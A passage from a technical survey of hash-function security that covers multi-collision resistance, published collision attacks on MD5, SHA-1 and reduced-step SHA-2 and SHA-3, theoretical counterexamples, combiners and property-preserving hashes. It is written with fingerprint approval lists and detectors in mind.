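The attacker can double this. They fix one hash value and number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, using each number as the first 256 bits of its input. For most of these numbers, some choice of the last 256 bits gives the fixed hash value. The program needs to store only the last 256 bits of each input, so the advice now holds about 3,900 inputs.

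For a function that behaves like a random one, a counting argument shows that no cleverer scheme gains much more. Consider a program that evaluates H on at most T inputs. It can choose K of them in at most T^K ways, and K given inputs collide with probability 2^(−n(K−1)), because the other K − 1 values must all equal the first. There are 2^S possible advice strings. The chance that even one of them leads the program to a K-way collision is therefore at most

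2^S · T^K / 2^(n(K−1)),

which falls below 1 when K is greater than (S + n)/(n − log₂ T). For S = 10^6, n = 256 and T = 2^64 this is about 5,210. Each further input makes the bound smaller by a factor of 2^192, so the attacker has practically no chance of reaching 5,220.

### Which functions might qualify

Many functions that are secure with a random key fail this test when someone fixes the key. One classic family computes g^x · h^y modulo a large prime, where the key is two random numbers g and h, and nobody can work out the power a for which g^a equals h. Anyone who finds a collision can compute a, so collisions are as hard to find as a. But if g and h are fixed, the attacker's advice can contain a, which is at most a few thousand bits long. The inputs (x, y), (x + a, y − 1), (x + 2a, y − 2) and so on all collide, so the attacker can print as many colliding inputs as time allows.

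Hash functions that process a long message block by block are also a problem. *Multi Collision Resistant Hash Functions and their Applications* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2017) cites Antoine Joux's result that collisions among many messages are no harder to find in such functions than collisions between two. An attacker could therefore use a short advice string to produce far more colliding messages than the string could hold.

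This leaves functions with short inputs and no known algebraic structure. SHA-256 restricted to 512-bit strings would be a natural example. The only evidence for its security would again be that cryptanalysts have failed to find an attack. The counting argument above doesn't apply directly to SHA-256 because it assumes a random function.

### What protocols gain from the bound

Cryptographers wanted this notion more for interactive proofs than for lists of fingerprints. In a *zero-knowledge argument*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the protocol uses a keyed hash function, the verifier normally has to choose and send the key first, which adds an extra message. A keyless function avoids this. In *Black-Box Separation Between Multi-Collision Resistance and Collision Resistance*, Mao and Zhang (2026) cite three-message zero-knowledge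 arguments, a result of Bitansky, Kalai and Paneth, as an application of multi-collision resistance. Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth describe an earlier three-message protocol that needed only standard assumptions but was secure only against verifiers with a bounded amount of advice.

Bitansky and Lin give a protocol in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier sends none. In this setting, a cheating prover's advice can contain a false statement together with a proof that the verifier will accept. The protocol cannot prevent this, but it limits the damage as the hash function does. The number of false statements that an efficient cheater can get accepted is not much larger than the size of the cheater's advice. The zero-knowledge guarantee is also weaker. Showing that a proof reveals nothing requires a simulator that produces similar proofs without knowing the secret, and theirs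 needs somewhat more than polynomial time.

A protocol with more messages can remove the remaining collisions. Suppose one party commits to a 512-bit string by sending its hash value, and stored collisions would let that party later claim any of 5,210 strings. The other party then sends a random 64-bit number r. The first party splits the string into eight 64-bit blocks, uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial over a field with 2^64 elements, and replies with the polynomial's value at r. Two different strings give the same reply for at most seven values of r. The 5,210 strings form about 13.6 million pairs, so the chance that any two strings give the same reply is at most about one in 200 billion, and the reply almost certainly leaves the party only one string it can claim.

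The cheating party can rarely find a new colliding string after seeing r. Otherwise, one could run the party repeatedly with different values of r and collect more colliding strings than the assumption allows.

*Collision Resistant Hashing for Paranoids* found more generally that some of the major applications of collision-resistant functions need only multi-collision resistance if the parties exchange more messages.

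### Why one pair is enough against a detector

A limit on how many colliding files an attacker can find does little for an operator who only compares hash values. The dishonest developer needs just two programs with the same hash value, one harmless and one harmful. If each fits into 512 bits, the pair takes up 1,024 bits of advice, and multi-collision resistance allows the attacker to have it. The limit would help only if the harm depended on how many different files shared one value, but the developer may want to distribute only one harmful program.

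Multi-collision resistance also puts no limit on how many hash values have known collisions. If we change a function that has this property so that it ignores the last bit of its input, the largest collision an attacker can print at most doubles. The new function therefore still satisfies the definition up to a factor of two, but anyone can produce a second preimage for any file by flipping its last bit. The developer of an approval list therefore cannot safely infer even second-preimage resistance from multi-collision resistance.

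The operator could copy the protocols and add a random check after each submission, but this would require storing a random r and a second value with every entry. A fresh salt achieves the same thing more simply.

### From many-way collisions back to ordinary ones

A detector needs protection against even a single colliding pair, so it would be useful to turn a function that resists many-way collisions into one that resists ordinary two-way collisions. Researchers have studied this question for keyed families, where the definition is simpler. For a function drawn at random from the family, the attacker must not be able to find t inputs with the same value. Because the key is random, t can be a small fixed number such as 3 and need not grow with the attacker's advice.

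The definition is meaningful only if t-way collisions exist. A function that shortens its input by one bit may send exactly two inputs to each value, so it has no 3-way collisions to find. To guarantee t-way collisions, the function must shorten its input by at least log₂ t bits.

Removing more bits is harder with multi-collision resistance than with ordinary collision resistance. If a function removes two bits and resists 4-way collisions, applying such a function twice removes four bits, but the result is only known to resist 10-way collisions. Nine inputs could share a final value without a 4-way collision at either stage, because three inputs could map to each of three intermediate values, and those three values could map to the same final value. A tenth input forces a 4-way collision at one of the stages.

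Berman and colleagues construct a keyed family that shortens n-bit inputs by √n bits and resists 6n²-way collisions. Its security proof assumes that it is hard to tell certain programs with varied outputs from programs with less varied ones. This assumption is not known to give ordinary collision resistance. For n = 1,024, the formulas give a function with 992-bit values. At least 4.3 billion inputs must share a single value, but the theorem protects only against attackers who have to find about 6.3 million inputs with the same value.

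In *Collision Resistance from Multi-collision Resistance for All Constant Parameters*, Buzek and Tessaro (2024) proved that, for any constant t, if t-way collision-resistant families exist, then so do ordinary collision-resistant families, provided the function shortens its input by some fixed fraction. Earlier proofs covered only t = 3 and t = 4. For the main step, suppose h turns 1,024 bits into 256 bits and nobody can find a 4-way collision in it. The input is split into two 512-bit halves, s and x.

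For a random s, consider the function that takes x and returns h(s, x). If this function is collision resistant, it is the function we want. If it isn't, an efficient program A can take s and find two different halves x_1 and x_2 with h(s, x_1) = h(s, x_2). We can then use A to define a second function that takes s, runs A to get x_1, and returns h(s, x_1). A collision in this second function gives two different halves s and s′ with the same result. Running A on each gives two inputs to h with that result, so we have four different inputs to h with the same value. By assumption nobody can find four such inputs, so the second function must be collision resistant if the first is not.

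The same step turns 16-way resistance into 4-way resistance. Repeating it covers every constant t, but each round halves the input length. The full proof must also handle programs that succeed only some of the time. Partly because of this, it guarantees only that attackers fail at infinitely many output lengths, which could leave many lengths unprotected.

A larger drawback is that the proof doesn't identify a usable function. The second function contains the program A, so nobody can write that function down without first having an attack on the first one. The theorem proves only that a collision-resistant family exists.

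Mao and Zhang have now shown that the usual kind of construction, called *black-box*, cannot turn a hash function that resists 3-way collisions into one that resists ordinary collisions. A black-box construction uses the given hash function only by evaluating it, and its security proof uses an attacker only by running it. They imagine a world with a random function f and a machine that returns a random collision for any function built from f, so no such function is collision-resistant. They prove that an efficient attacker with access to the machine still has almost no chance of finding three inputs with the same value under f. So f resists 3-way collisions even though no function built from it resists ordinary ones, which rules out a black-box construction.

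They prove the same for each step from K + 1 to K when K is constant, and leave open what happens when K grows with the output length. *Collision Resistant Hashing for Paranoids* had claimed the result for K = 2, but others later found a flaw in its proof. Buzek and Tessaro's theorem is consistent with the new result because their second function has an attacker's program built into it, which a black-box construction does not allow.

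All of these theorems are about functions drawn at random from a family, so none of them yields a collision-resistant function without a key.

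## Counterexamples to collision-resistance assumptions

People trust an unkeyed hash function because cryptanalysts have tried and failed to find collisions in it. Cryptanalysts eventually found collisions in MD5 and SHA-1. Theorists have also built artificial functions to refute more general assumptions, such as that a function with one security property must have another, or that a good function for short inputs always yields a good one for long inputs. Only some of these results matter to the operator of a fingerprint list.

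### MD5 and SHA-1

Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992, and Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues published collisions for it in August 2004. Others soon found faster attacks. One from 2013 takes about 2^18 (262,144) evaluations, compared with 2^64 for a birthday search.

The attacker picks a small difference between two messages and plans how it should spread through the steps of the function and cancel out at the end. A random pair of messages almost never follows the plan. But the attacker knows the function, so they can choose message bits that make the early steps go as planned and leave only the later steps to chance.

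In the simplest collisions, the two files begin identically, differ in one or two blocks of random-looking data, and then continue identically. A *chosen-prefix collision* is more useful to a forger, who starts with two different files of their choice and computes extra data for each so that the hashes match. By 2009, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger had reduced the work for MD5 to about 2^39, which takes hours on an ordinary PC. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin presented the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in 2020. It took about 2^63.4 work, which they estimated would cost $45,000 in rented graphics cards, compared with 2^61.2 work and $11,000 for a simple collision. They used it to make two PGP keys with different owners' names, so that a signature vouching for one key also vouched for the other.

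Attackers had already used a chosen-prefix collision by then. Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, infected computers in the Middle East and spread partly by posing as a Windows update. Its makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 value. A Microsoft licensing service signed the harmless one, and the signature was equally valid for the other, so Flame's makers could sign programs in Microsoft's name.

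The same attack works against a list of MD5 or SHA-1 values. Many file formats tolerate extra data, so the added blocks need not change what either file shows. As a partial defence, the operator can check each file for traces of known collision attacks before adding it to the list. Stevens showed in 2013 that a single file often carries recognisable traces of such an attack.

Files are in less danger if their makers had no interest in a false match, because nobody knows of a practical second-preimage attack, even on MD5. An attack from 2009 finds MD5 preimages with about 2^123.4 work, slightly less than the 2^128 of brute force. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on that attack.

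### How far attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3 reach

SHA-256 processes each block of a message in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress on versions with fewer steps. In 2013 Florian Mendel, Tomislav Nad and Martin Schläffer described a collision attack on 31 steps with a complexity of about 2^65.5. The attack remained theoretical until *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (2024) presented a colliding pair of messages, which took 1.2 hours to find on 64 processor threads.

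For 12 years, no collision attack on SHA-256 got past 31 steps. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) reached 37 by automating part of the search that earlier researchers had done by hand. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gave practical attacks on 35 steps of both SHA-256 and SHA-512. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), reached 38 steps of SHA-256 and 39 of SHA-512.

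This is fast progress after a long standstill, but the computation required rises steeply with each additional step. The follow-up gives a practical attack on 36 steps of SHA-256 with complexity 2^58.1 and an attack on 38 steps with complexity 2^104.3, so two more steps multiply the computation by about 2^46. The method no longer gives an effective attack on SHA-256 at 39 steps, and the full function has 64.

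Attackers can find collisions for more steps of SHA-256 if they may also choose the starting value. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) reports a 38-step collision of this kind, found by combining a SAT solver with computer algebra. The solver alone reached 28 steps. Standard SHA-256 has a fixed starting value, so such pairs are not collisions for it, even when it is shortened to the same number of steps.

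SHA-3 has a different design with 24 rounds, each of which does far more than one step of SHA-2. *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) lists practical collisions for five rounds of SHA3-256 and reduces the complexity of a collision attack on five rounds of SHA3-384 from 2^170.73 to 2^164.11. The table gives the collision attack that covers the most steps or rounds of each function.

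| Function | Steps or rounds in full | Steps or rounds attacked | Cost of that attack | Birthday search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 64 | 38 | 2^104.3 | 2^128 |
| SHA-512 | 80 | 39 | 2^178 | 2^256 |
| SHA3-256 | 24 | 5 | practical | 2^128 |
| SHA3-384 | 24 | 5 | 2^164.11 | 2^192 |
| SHA3-512 | 24 | 4 | 2^225.29 | 2^256 |

Preimage attacks reach more steps of SHA-2 than collision attacks do. Guo and colleagues have attacked 47 steps of SHA-256 and 51 of SHA-512. But such attacks can take almost as much work as brute force. One from 2009 on 43 steps of SHA-256 has a complexity of 2^254.9, compared with 2^256 for brute force.

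None of these attacks threatens a list of SHA-256 or SHA-3 values today. An operator who expects to keep a list for decades should still plan to change the function, because within two years of the first MD5 collision, finding new ones took very little computation.

### Functions that have one property and lack another

A collision-resistant function can reveal its inputs. Suppose h is a collision-resistant function with 256-bit values, and a new function with 257-bit values is built from it. If the input x is exactly 256 bits long, the new value is a 1 followed by x. Otherwise, it is a 0 followed by h(x). Two different inputs can't share a value that begins with 1, and if they share a value that begins with 0, they are a collision in h. Collisions are therefore as hard to find as before, but anyone who sees a value beginning with 1 can read the input from the remaining bits.

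This is consistent with the rule that collision resistance implies preimage resistance for functions that compress a lot, because the rule concerns random inputs of one fixed length, and the new function treats a random 512-bit input normally.

Collision resistance doesn't guarantee that every hash value is hard to invert. Rogaway and Shrimpton show this with an example that keeps all lengths the same. They dislike examples that lengthen the output, since a designer who works with 160-bit functions learns little from a 161-bit one. They modify a collision-resistant function so that the all-zeros message hashes to the all-zeros value, and any message that previously hashed to that value gets the all-zeros message's old value instead. Every collision in the new function gives a collision in the old one, so the new function is still collision resistant, but everyone knows a preimage of the all-zeros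 value.

The copying function would be harmless for a list of picture fingerprints, because no real picture is 32 bytes long. A leaked list of fingerprints of passwords, telephone numbers or short messages could expose the originals, because a similar function could copy inputs of those lengths.

A hash function can be second-preimage resistant without being collision resistant. Rogaway and Shrimpton give an example in which the all-zeros and all-ones messages have the same hash value. For m-bit messages, this collision raises an attacker's chance of finding a second preimage for a random message by at most 2^(1−m), which is 2^−511 for 512-bit messages.

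How much a planted collision threatens a list of approved fingerprints depends on which two messages the designer picks. A collision between all zeros and all ones is useless to an attacker. But a designer who makes a harmless program collide with a harmful one can have the first approved and then distribute the second. Tests on random files would not reveal the pair.

A random public key does not help if the planted pair changes with the key. Roughly, another of Rogaway and Shrimpton's functions gives the same value to two messages under each key K, one made of ones followed by s and the other of zeros followed by s, where s is the hash of a fixed string c under K. Anyone who knows K can compute s and write down both messages. Someone who has to name one of them before K exists can't do this, because s is unpredictable. With such a function, an approval list would be safe from this attack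 if its operator drew a fresh salt after each submission, but not if it used one published salt.

A family can also contain a bad member and still be collision resistant. Suppose a family has 2^128 keys, and under one of them the function returns zeros for every message. Any two messages collide under that key, but a random draw picks it with probability 2^−128, so the family remains secure. A proof about a family therefore gives no assurance about a particular member unless that member was drawn at random.

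### Ciphers and one-way permutations are not enough

Designers often build hash functions from block ciphers. The usual assumption about a block cipher is that nobody without the key can tell its outputs from those of a random permutation. Black's *The Ideal-Cipher Model, Revisited* gives an example in which this assumption holds but the hash function fails.

The example uses the Matyas–Meyer–Oseas construction, which combines a current value h and a message block m into the new value E_h(m) ⊕ m, where E_h is encryption under the key h and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Black alters a good cipher so that every key encrypts to itself, meaning E_K(K) = K. Someone who doesn't know the random key is very unlikely to notice. In the hash function, however, the current value serves as the key, and anyone can compute it. An attacker can choose any first block, compute the resulting value h, and use h as the second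 block. The new value is then E_h(h) ⊕ h = h ⊕ h = 0, so every choice of first block gives a message with the same hash value.

In 1998 Daniel Simon proved more generally that no black-box construction can build a compressing, collision-resistant function from a one-way permutation. A one-way permutation maps the strings of a given length to strings of the same length, gives each input a different output, and is hard to invert. It has no collisions, but it doesn't compress its input.

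Simon combined a random permutation with the kind of collision-finding machine that Mao and Zhang later used, and proved that the permutation remains hard to invert. Each of the two colliding inputs the machine returns is random on its own, so evaluating the function on either one helps an attacker no more than evaluating it on a random input. The attacker learns something new only from the relation between the two inputs, and he proved that this helps very little.

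The theorem does not give an attack on any real function, and it does not rule out constructions, such as the family g^x · h^y, based on more specific problems. But it explains why an operator should not take decades of failed preimage attacks on a function as evidence that it resists collisions. Collisions have been found in MD5, for example, even though it has resisted preimage attacks.

### Many collisions for little more than the price of one

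Joux's result about collisions among many messages dates from 2004 and applies to Merkle–Damgård functions such as MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2.

The attacker first finds two blocks that lead from the starting value to the same intermediate value, and then two more blocks that collide from there. Either first block can go with either second block, so four messages now have the same hash value. After t such searches there are 2^t colliding messages, all of the same length, so they still collide after the final length block is added. The total work is t times that of finding one collision. For a 256-bit function, finding four colliding messages takes about 2 · 2^128 evaluations, whereas a random function without this inner structure would require about 2^192. With MD5 collisions at 2^18 evaluations each, 30 searches give over a billion colliding messages for about 7.9 million evaluations.

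The result does not further weaken a list of single hash values, because one colliding pair is already enough to attack it. It does matter to an operator who stores two different hash values for each file. MD5 and SHA-1 together give 288 bits, so a birthday search on the combined value would take about 2^144 evaluations. But an attacker can make 2^80 messages that collide under MD5 with only 80 collision searches, then look among them for two that also collide under SHA-1. This takes about 2^80 evaluations, roughly as many as a birthday search on SHA-1 alone. Storing both values is still safer than storing either one, because a pair of files must collide under both functions, and the faster attacks on SHA-1 do not obviously work within such a restricted set.

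### Properties that get lost between short and long inputs

Merkle–Damgård hashing preserves the collision resistance of its compression function only because the final block encodes the message length. A collision-resistant compression function can have a known block B that leaves the starting value unchanged. Without the length encoding, adding B to the front of any message would then produce a second message with the same hash.

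Other properties don't carry over even with the length block. In *Seven-Property-Preserving Iterated Hashing*, Andreeva, Neven and colleagues (2007) checked which of Rogaway and Shrimpton's seven properties each of eleven existing constructions preserves. None is known to preserve more than three. Merkle–Damgård preserves only collision resistance and the difficulty of inverting any hash value fixed in advance (ePre).

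An iterated hash can lack second-preimage resistance even when its compression function has it. For example, a second-preimage-resistant compression function can be modified to return the hash's starting value whenever the current value it receives is the starting value. A random input to the compression function has that current value with probability 2^−n, so a random challenge almost never reveals the change. But every hash computation begins at the starting value and therefore never leaves it, so all messages get the same hash.

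None of the eleven constructions preserves aSec, the form of second-preimage resistance that suits a fixed function. An operator who relies on aSec has to assume it for SHA-256 as a whole, because assuming it for the part that processes one block does not prove it for the function that hashes complete files.

Andreeva and colleagues also designed a construction that preserves all seven properties. Their proof relies on a second, ideal random function with short inputs, which the construction calls at most 56 times for a message of 2^64 bits in 512-bit blocks. They leave open whether any construction can preserve all seven without such a function.

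Finding a second file with the same hash as a given file (a second preimage) is a little easier when the given file is long, even if the small function has no such flaw. Xuejia Lai and James Massey had claimed that finding a second preimage is as hard for the full function as for the small one. Richard Dean refuted this in 1999, and John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier extended the attack in 2005. Hashing a long file produces many intermediate values, and an attacker needs to reach only one of them before copying the rest of the file. The two files must also have the same length, so the attacker first uses collisions to prepare an opening that can have many different lengths but always leads to the same intermediate value.

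A one-gigabyte video has about 2^24 blocks, so finding a different file with the same SHA-256 value takes roughly 2^232 evaluations instead of 2^256. This is still infeasible, but an operator who shortens hash values to save space should allow for the loss of security.

### A combiner that made things worse

An operator who doesn't fully trust either of two hash functions may want a *combiner*, which uses both and remains secure as long as one of them is. Concatenating the two hash values protects against collisions, because a collision for the pair is a collision for each function, but it doubles the storage. Combining them with ⊕ keeps the value short but isn't safe, because if the two functions are the same, every file gets the value zero.

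Krzysztof Pietrzak proved in 2008 that a combiner of two n-bit hash functions must output nearly 2n bits if an explicit reduction must turn every collision in the combiner into collisions in both functions. In 2013 Arno Mittelbach tried to get around this limit with a keyed combiner that outputs only n bits. He assumed that one of the functions is ideal and that the attacker designs the other, and offered a proof that finding a collision in the combiner takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations.

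Mennink and Preneel, in *Breaking and Fixing Cryptophia's Short Combiner*, found a collision with two. The combiner first scrambles each message block m by using both functions and several published random keys. Suppose that R is the ideal function. Mennink and Preneel design the other function so that, apart from a constant, the scrambled block becomes

R(1, m ⊕ k_1) ⊕ R(1, m ⊕ k_3).

If an attacker replaces m with m ⊕ k_1 ⊕ k_3, the two terms swap and the result stays the same, so the original and altered blocks always collide. This works for any block, so the attacker can also produce a second preimage for a message chosen in advance.

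The error in Mittelbach's proof was to analyze how unpredictable one scrambled block is and assume, without checking, that the scrambled blocks of two messages would differ. Mennink and Preneel repaired the design by adding a separate random key to each function's input, and proved that the repaired version achieves the original security up to a constant factor.

Operators who store two hash values per file don't face this problem, but those who combine the values into a shorter one depend on a more delicate proof and on keys drawn at random after both functions were designed.

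### A formula for collisions nobody can write out

*A Formula That Generates Hash Collisions* (Brockmann, 2018) gives collisions for MD5 without evaluating the function. Suppose a message consists of one block B, repeated. MD5 has 2^128 possible intermediate values, so after at most 2^128 repetitions the sequence of values must have entered a cycle. The length of the cycle is unknown, but it is a whole number between 1 and 2^128, so it divides (2^128)!, the product of all those numbers. A message with 2^128 copies of B and one with 2^128 + (2^128)! copies therefore end at the same point in the cycle.

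With eight possible intermediate values, the two messages would have 8 and 40,328 blocks. For MD5, the number of blocks in the longer message has about 2^135 binary digits, so nobody could write out the number, let alone the message. The length block doesn't prevent the collision, because MD5 records only the last 64 bits of the length, which are the same for both messages. The standards for SHA-1 and SHA-256 limit messages to fewer than 2^64 bits, so the formula's messages are too long for those functions.

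Brockmann points out that two textbook definitions require an efficient attacker to "output" two colliding messages without saying that the attacker must write them in full. If the formula counts as output, the attacker wins even against a randomly keyed family, and even if it has to name the messages before seeing the key. Requiring the attacker to write out the messages, or limiting their length, fixes the problem. No platform will ever receive a file containing either message, so the formula has no effect on a fingerprint list.

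### Proofs that assume an ideal function

Many security proofs replace the hash function with a *random oracle*, a truly random function that everyone, including the attacker, can evaluate but which has no program to study. Users then run the scheme with a real function such as SHA-256. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi designed a signature scheme that is provably secure with a random oracle but reveals its signing key with every real hash function.

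Black adapts the idea to a hash function built from a block cipher. The function treats its input as a program π, a counter c and a desired value v. It compares the program's results with the cipher's for as many keys as the program has bits. If they all match, the function outputs v. Otherwise, it hashes the input in a normal, secure way.

If the cipher is ideal, the special case almost never occurs. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits, and each one matches L random 128-bit results with probability 2^(−128L), so the chance that any of them works is at most 2^(−127L). But a short program can compute a real cipher such as AES. The attacker puts that program into the input, chooses any v, and changes only the counter to produce as many messages that hash to v as they like. This makes collisions, preimages and second preimages trivial to find, whichever real cipher the designer uses.

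When Black wrote the paper, the only schemes with such a proof that anyone had broken were ones designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, weakens that reassurance by attacking a type of proof system that others had developed for practical use. In such a system, a prover convinces a verifier that a large computation has a certain output. In the original protocol, the verifier sends random challenges. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover instead computes each challenge as a hash of the messages so far, so the two don't need to interact.

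For any hash function, Khovratovich and colleagues construct a computation for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false output. The computation evaluates the hash function, so it can compute the challenge in advance and introduce an error that the challenge won't detect. They can also rewrite any computation so that it gives the same outputs but permits a false proof. The security of a computation's proofs therefore depends on how the computation is written as well as on what it does.

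The attack needs no collision in the hash function, but the attacker must choose a computation that contains the function. A platform that compares uploads with a list of SHA-256 values does not run computations chosen by uploaders, so neither this attack nor Black's example applies to it.

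## Similarity-preserving hashes with security proofs

A list of SHA-256 values misses edited copies. A fingerprint that should catch them must match similar inputs and must not match dissimilar ones, even when an attacker chooses the inputs. Collision resistance is the wrong requirement because it treats every match between two different files as a failure, even a match between a picture and its recompressed copy. It also doesn't cover pairs of hash values that differ slightly, which a tolerant detector would accept as a match.

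Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019) give such a definition in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*. A *property-preserving hash* consists of a compressing function h and a public procedure Eval, which decides from h(x) and h(y) alone whether x and y have a certain relation. They mainly study closeness in *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two strings of equal length differ. For example, 0110 and 0011 have distance 2.

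Their constructions leave a gap between close and far. For a centre d and a width ε, two strings are close if their distance is at most d(1−ε) and far if it is at least d(1+ε). Eval may return either result for distances in between. With d = 20 and ε = 0.5, strings at distance 10 or less must match and strings at distance 30 or more must not.

Older tools for noisy data, such as secure sketches and fuzzy extractors, protect against evasion but not against forgery. Boyle and colleagues give the example of face recognition. With a secure sketch, small changes in a person's appearance don't prevent a match, but someone might still be able to alter her face slightly and pass as a completely different person.

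### Four levels of access

How strong the guarantee is depends on what the attacker knows when choosing x and y. Boyle and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- *Non-robust*: the attacker knows nothing about h, as if x and y had to be fixed before anyone drew the function.
- *Evaluation-oracle*: the attacker can submit pairs of inputs and see whether Eval calls them close or far.
- *Double-oracle*: the attacker can also see hash values and submit them to Eval.
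- *Direct access*: the attacker has the full description of h.

The second level adds nothing to the first if Eval must be correct on every pair, because the attacker knows x and y and can work out the correct answer themselves. If there is a gap, however, the answers for pairs inside it depend on h, and an attacker can use them to reconstruct h.

A designer can get from the second level to the third by encrypting the hash values with a secret key that is part of the function's description. Eval decrypts the values before comparing them. The encryption doesn't protect against someone who has the description, so a detector that outsiders can copy needs the fourth level.

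Let P(x, y) be 1 if the two inputs are far apart, 0 if they are close and ? if they are in the gap. A family of functions has *direct-access robustness* if, for every efficient attacker A,

Pr[ h drawn at random; (x, y) ← A(h) : P(x, y) ≠ ? and Eval(h, h(x), h(y)) ≠ P(x, y) ] is negligible.

This definition has the same form as the keyed definition of collision resistance, with h in place of the public key. If only identical inputs count as close, the two are the same.

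### Why linear hashes fail

Many hashes that preserve distance are linear. Each row of a matrix of zeros and ones selects some input positions, and the corresponding output bit is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. In 1998 Eyal Kushilevitz, Rafail Ostrovsky and Yuval Rabani described a scheme from which one can derive such a hash, with a random matrix of mostly zeros.

Such a hash works well for inputs fixed in advance. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits and the matrix has 200 rows, with ones in a random 1% of its entries. The hashes of two strings at distance 10 then differ in about 18 of the 200 bits, while those of two strings at distance 300 differ in about 100.

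An attacker who has the matrix can easily find very different inputs with the same hash. If the rows are 1100 and 0011, the first output bit is the sum modulo 2 of the first two input bits, and the second is the sum modulo 2 of the last two. The strings 0000 and 1111 therefore both hash to 00, although they differ in every bit.

The same thing happens with any linear hash that compresses, because h(x) ⊕ h(y) = h(x ⊕ y). If h(z) = 0, then x and x ⊕ z have the same hash. Gaussian elimination finds all such strings z. In the example with 1,000 bits and 200 rows, there are at least 2^800 of them, and a typical one flips about half of the input bits. The attacker gets second preimages as well as collisions, since the same z works for every file on the list.

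Hiding the matrix may not be enough either. Moritz Hardt and David Woodruff showed in 2013 that an attacker can break any linear hash for a gap version of Euclidean distance just by submitting inputs and seeing Eval's outputs. Boyle and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of Hamming distance.

### Hashing many subsets of positions

The main construction by Boyle and colleagues uses an ordinary collision-resistant hash g. The description of h contains a list of subsets of the input positions, and h(x) is the list of hashes produced by applying g to the bits of x in each subset. Eval counts how many of these hashes differ between two inputs and classifies the inputs as close if the count is below a threshold.

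Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits and there are 200 random subsets of 10 positions each. If two strings differ in 10 positions, a random subset misses all of them with probability 0.904, so about 19 subsets contain a difference. If the strings differ in 300 positions, the probability falls to 0.028, and about 194 subsets contain a difference. A threshold of 100 separates the two cases easily.

This small version doesn't compress, because its 200 SHA-256 values take up 51,200 bits. It is also unsafe once the attacker sees the subsets. A position belongs to two subsets on average, but about 134 of the 1,000 positions belong to none, and an attacker can change all of those without changing any hash.

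Real schemes therefore need longer inputs and a more careful choice of subsets. Boyle and colleagues use an *expander graph*, which assigns each position to the same number of subsets so that even a badly chosen group of positions touches many subsets. Holmgren, Liu and colleagues later proved in *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* that a random graph is good enough with overwhelming probability.

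For inputs of a million bits, one could assign each bit position to 10 of 1,000 subsets at random. Each subset then has about 10,000 positions, and the 1,000 SHA-256 values take up 256,000 bits, about a quarter of the input's length. Eval could classify two inputs as close if at most 100 of their corresponding hash values differ.

Ten changed positions can touch at most 10 · 10 = 100 subsets, so strings at distance 10 or less always match. For far strings, we need every set of 30 positions to touch more than 100 subsets. There are about 10^148 ways to choose 30 positions and about 10^140 ways to choose 100 subsets. The probability that 30 given positions touch only subsets among a given 100 is at most 10^−300. The probability that the random assignment has any set of 30 positions touching 100 or fewer subsets is therefore at most about 10^148 · 10^140 · 10^−300 = 10^−12.

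Suppose an attacker finds two strings that match despite being at distance 30 or more. At least 101 subsets contain a difference, but at most 100 hash values differ. So in at least one subset, the two strings have different bits but the same SHA-256 value, which is a SHA-256 collision.

The drawback is a very small tolerance, in this case 10 changed bits in a million. The scheme can compress a million-bit input only if it uses at most about 3,900 subsets. If each position belongs to 10 of them, Eval can tolerate fewer than 400 changed bits, or 0.04% of the input.

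A second construction by Boyle and colleagues tolerates more changes, up to a constant fraction of n/log n for n-bit inputs. It keeps the sparse linear hash but accepts only inputs with few ones, so adding a typical z no longer gives a valid input. An extra step first converts any string into a longer one with few ones. The scheme's security depends on a new assumption that, for a random sparse matrix, it is hard to find a string with many ones whose hash has few ones.

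### How short the values can be

A hash that compresses a million bits to 256,000 must have an enormous number of far collisions, which are pairs of strings at distance 30 or more with the same hash value. If it had none, all the strings with a given value would lie within distance 30 of each other. Only about 2^490 strings lie that close to a given million-bit string, so the hash values would need more than 999,500 bits. Boyle and colleagues call this the packing argument. The scheme is secure only because far collisions are hard to find.

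Holmgren and colleagues show that collision resistance is also necessary for exact Hamming distance, where Eval must decide whether the distance is at most t, with no gap. Suppose an attacker finds two different strings x and x′ with the same hash value. The attacker can then easily find a string y that is within distance t of x but not of x′. If x and x′ are more than t apart, y can be x itself. Otherwise, the attacker makes y by changing x in t positions where it agrees with x′. Eval receives the same two hash values for (x, y) as for (x′, y), so it gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one.

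Communication problems also give a lower limit on the length of a hash value. Suppose Alice knows x, Bob knows y, and Alice may send Bob one message. If she sends h(x), Bob can compute h(y) and run Eval to decide whether x and y are similar. A hash value therefore can't be shorter than the shortest message that lets Bob decide this.

This rules out any compression for some questions, such as whether x is larger than y. Given h(x), Bob could compare x with numbers of his choice and find it by binary search, so h(x) must contain all the information in x. If Eval may answer either way when the two numbers are within k of each other, h(x) can be up to log₂ k + 1 bits shorter than x. For 32-bit numbers and k = 1,024, h(x) still needs at least 21 bits.

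Similarly, no property-preserving hash can shorten million-bit strings by even one bit if it must distinguish Hamming distances up to 499,500 from distances of 500,500 or more.

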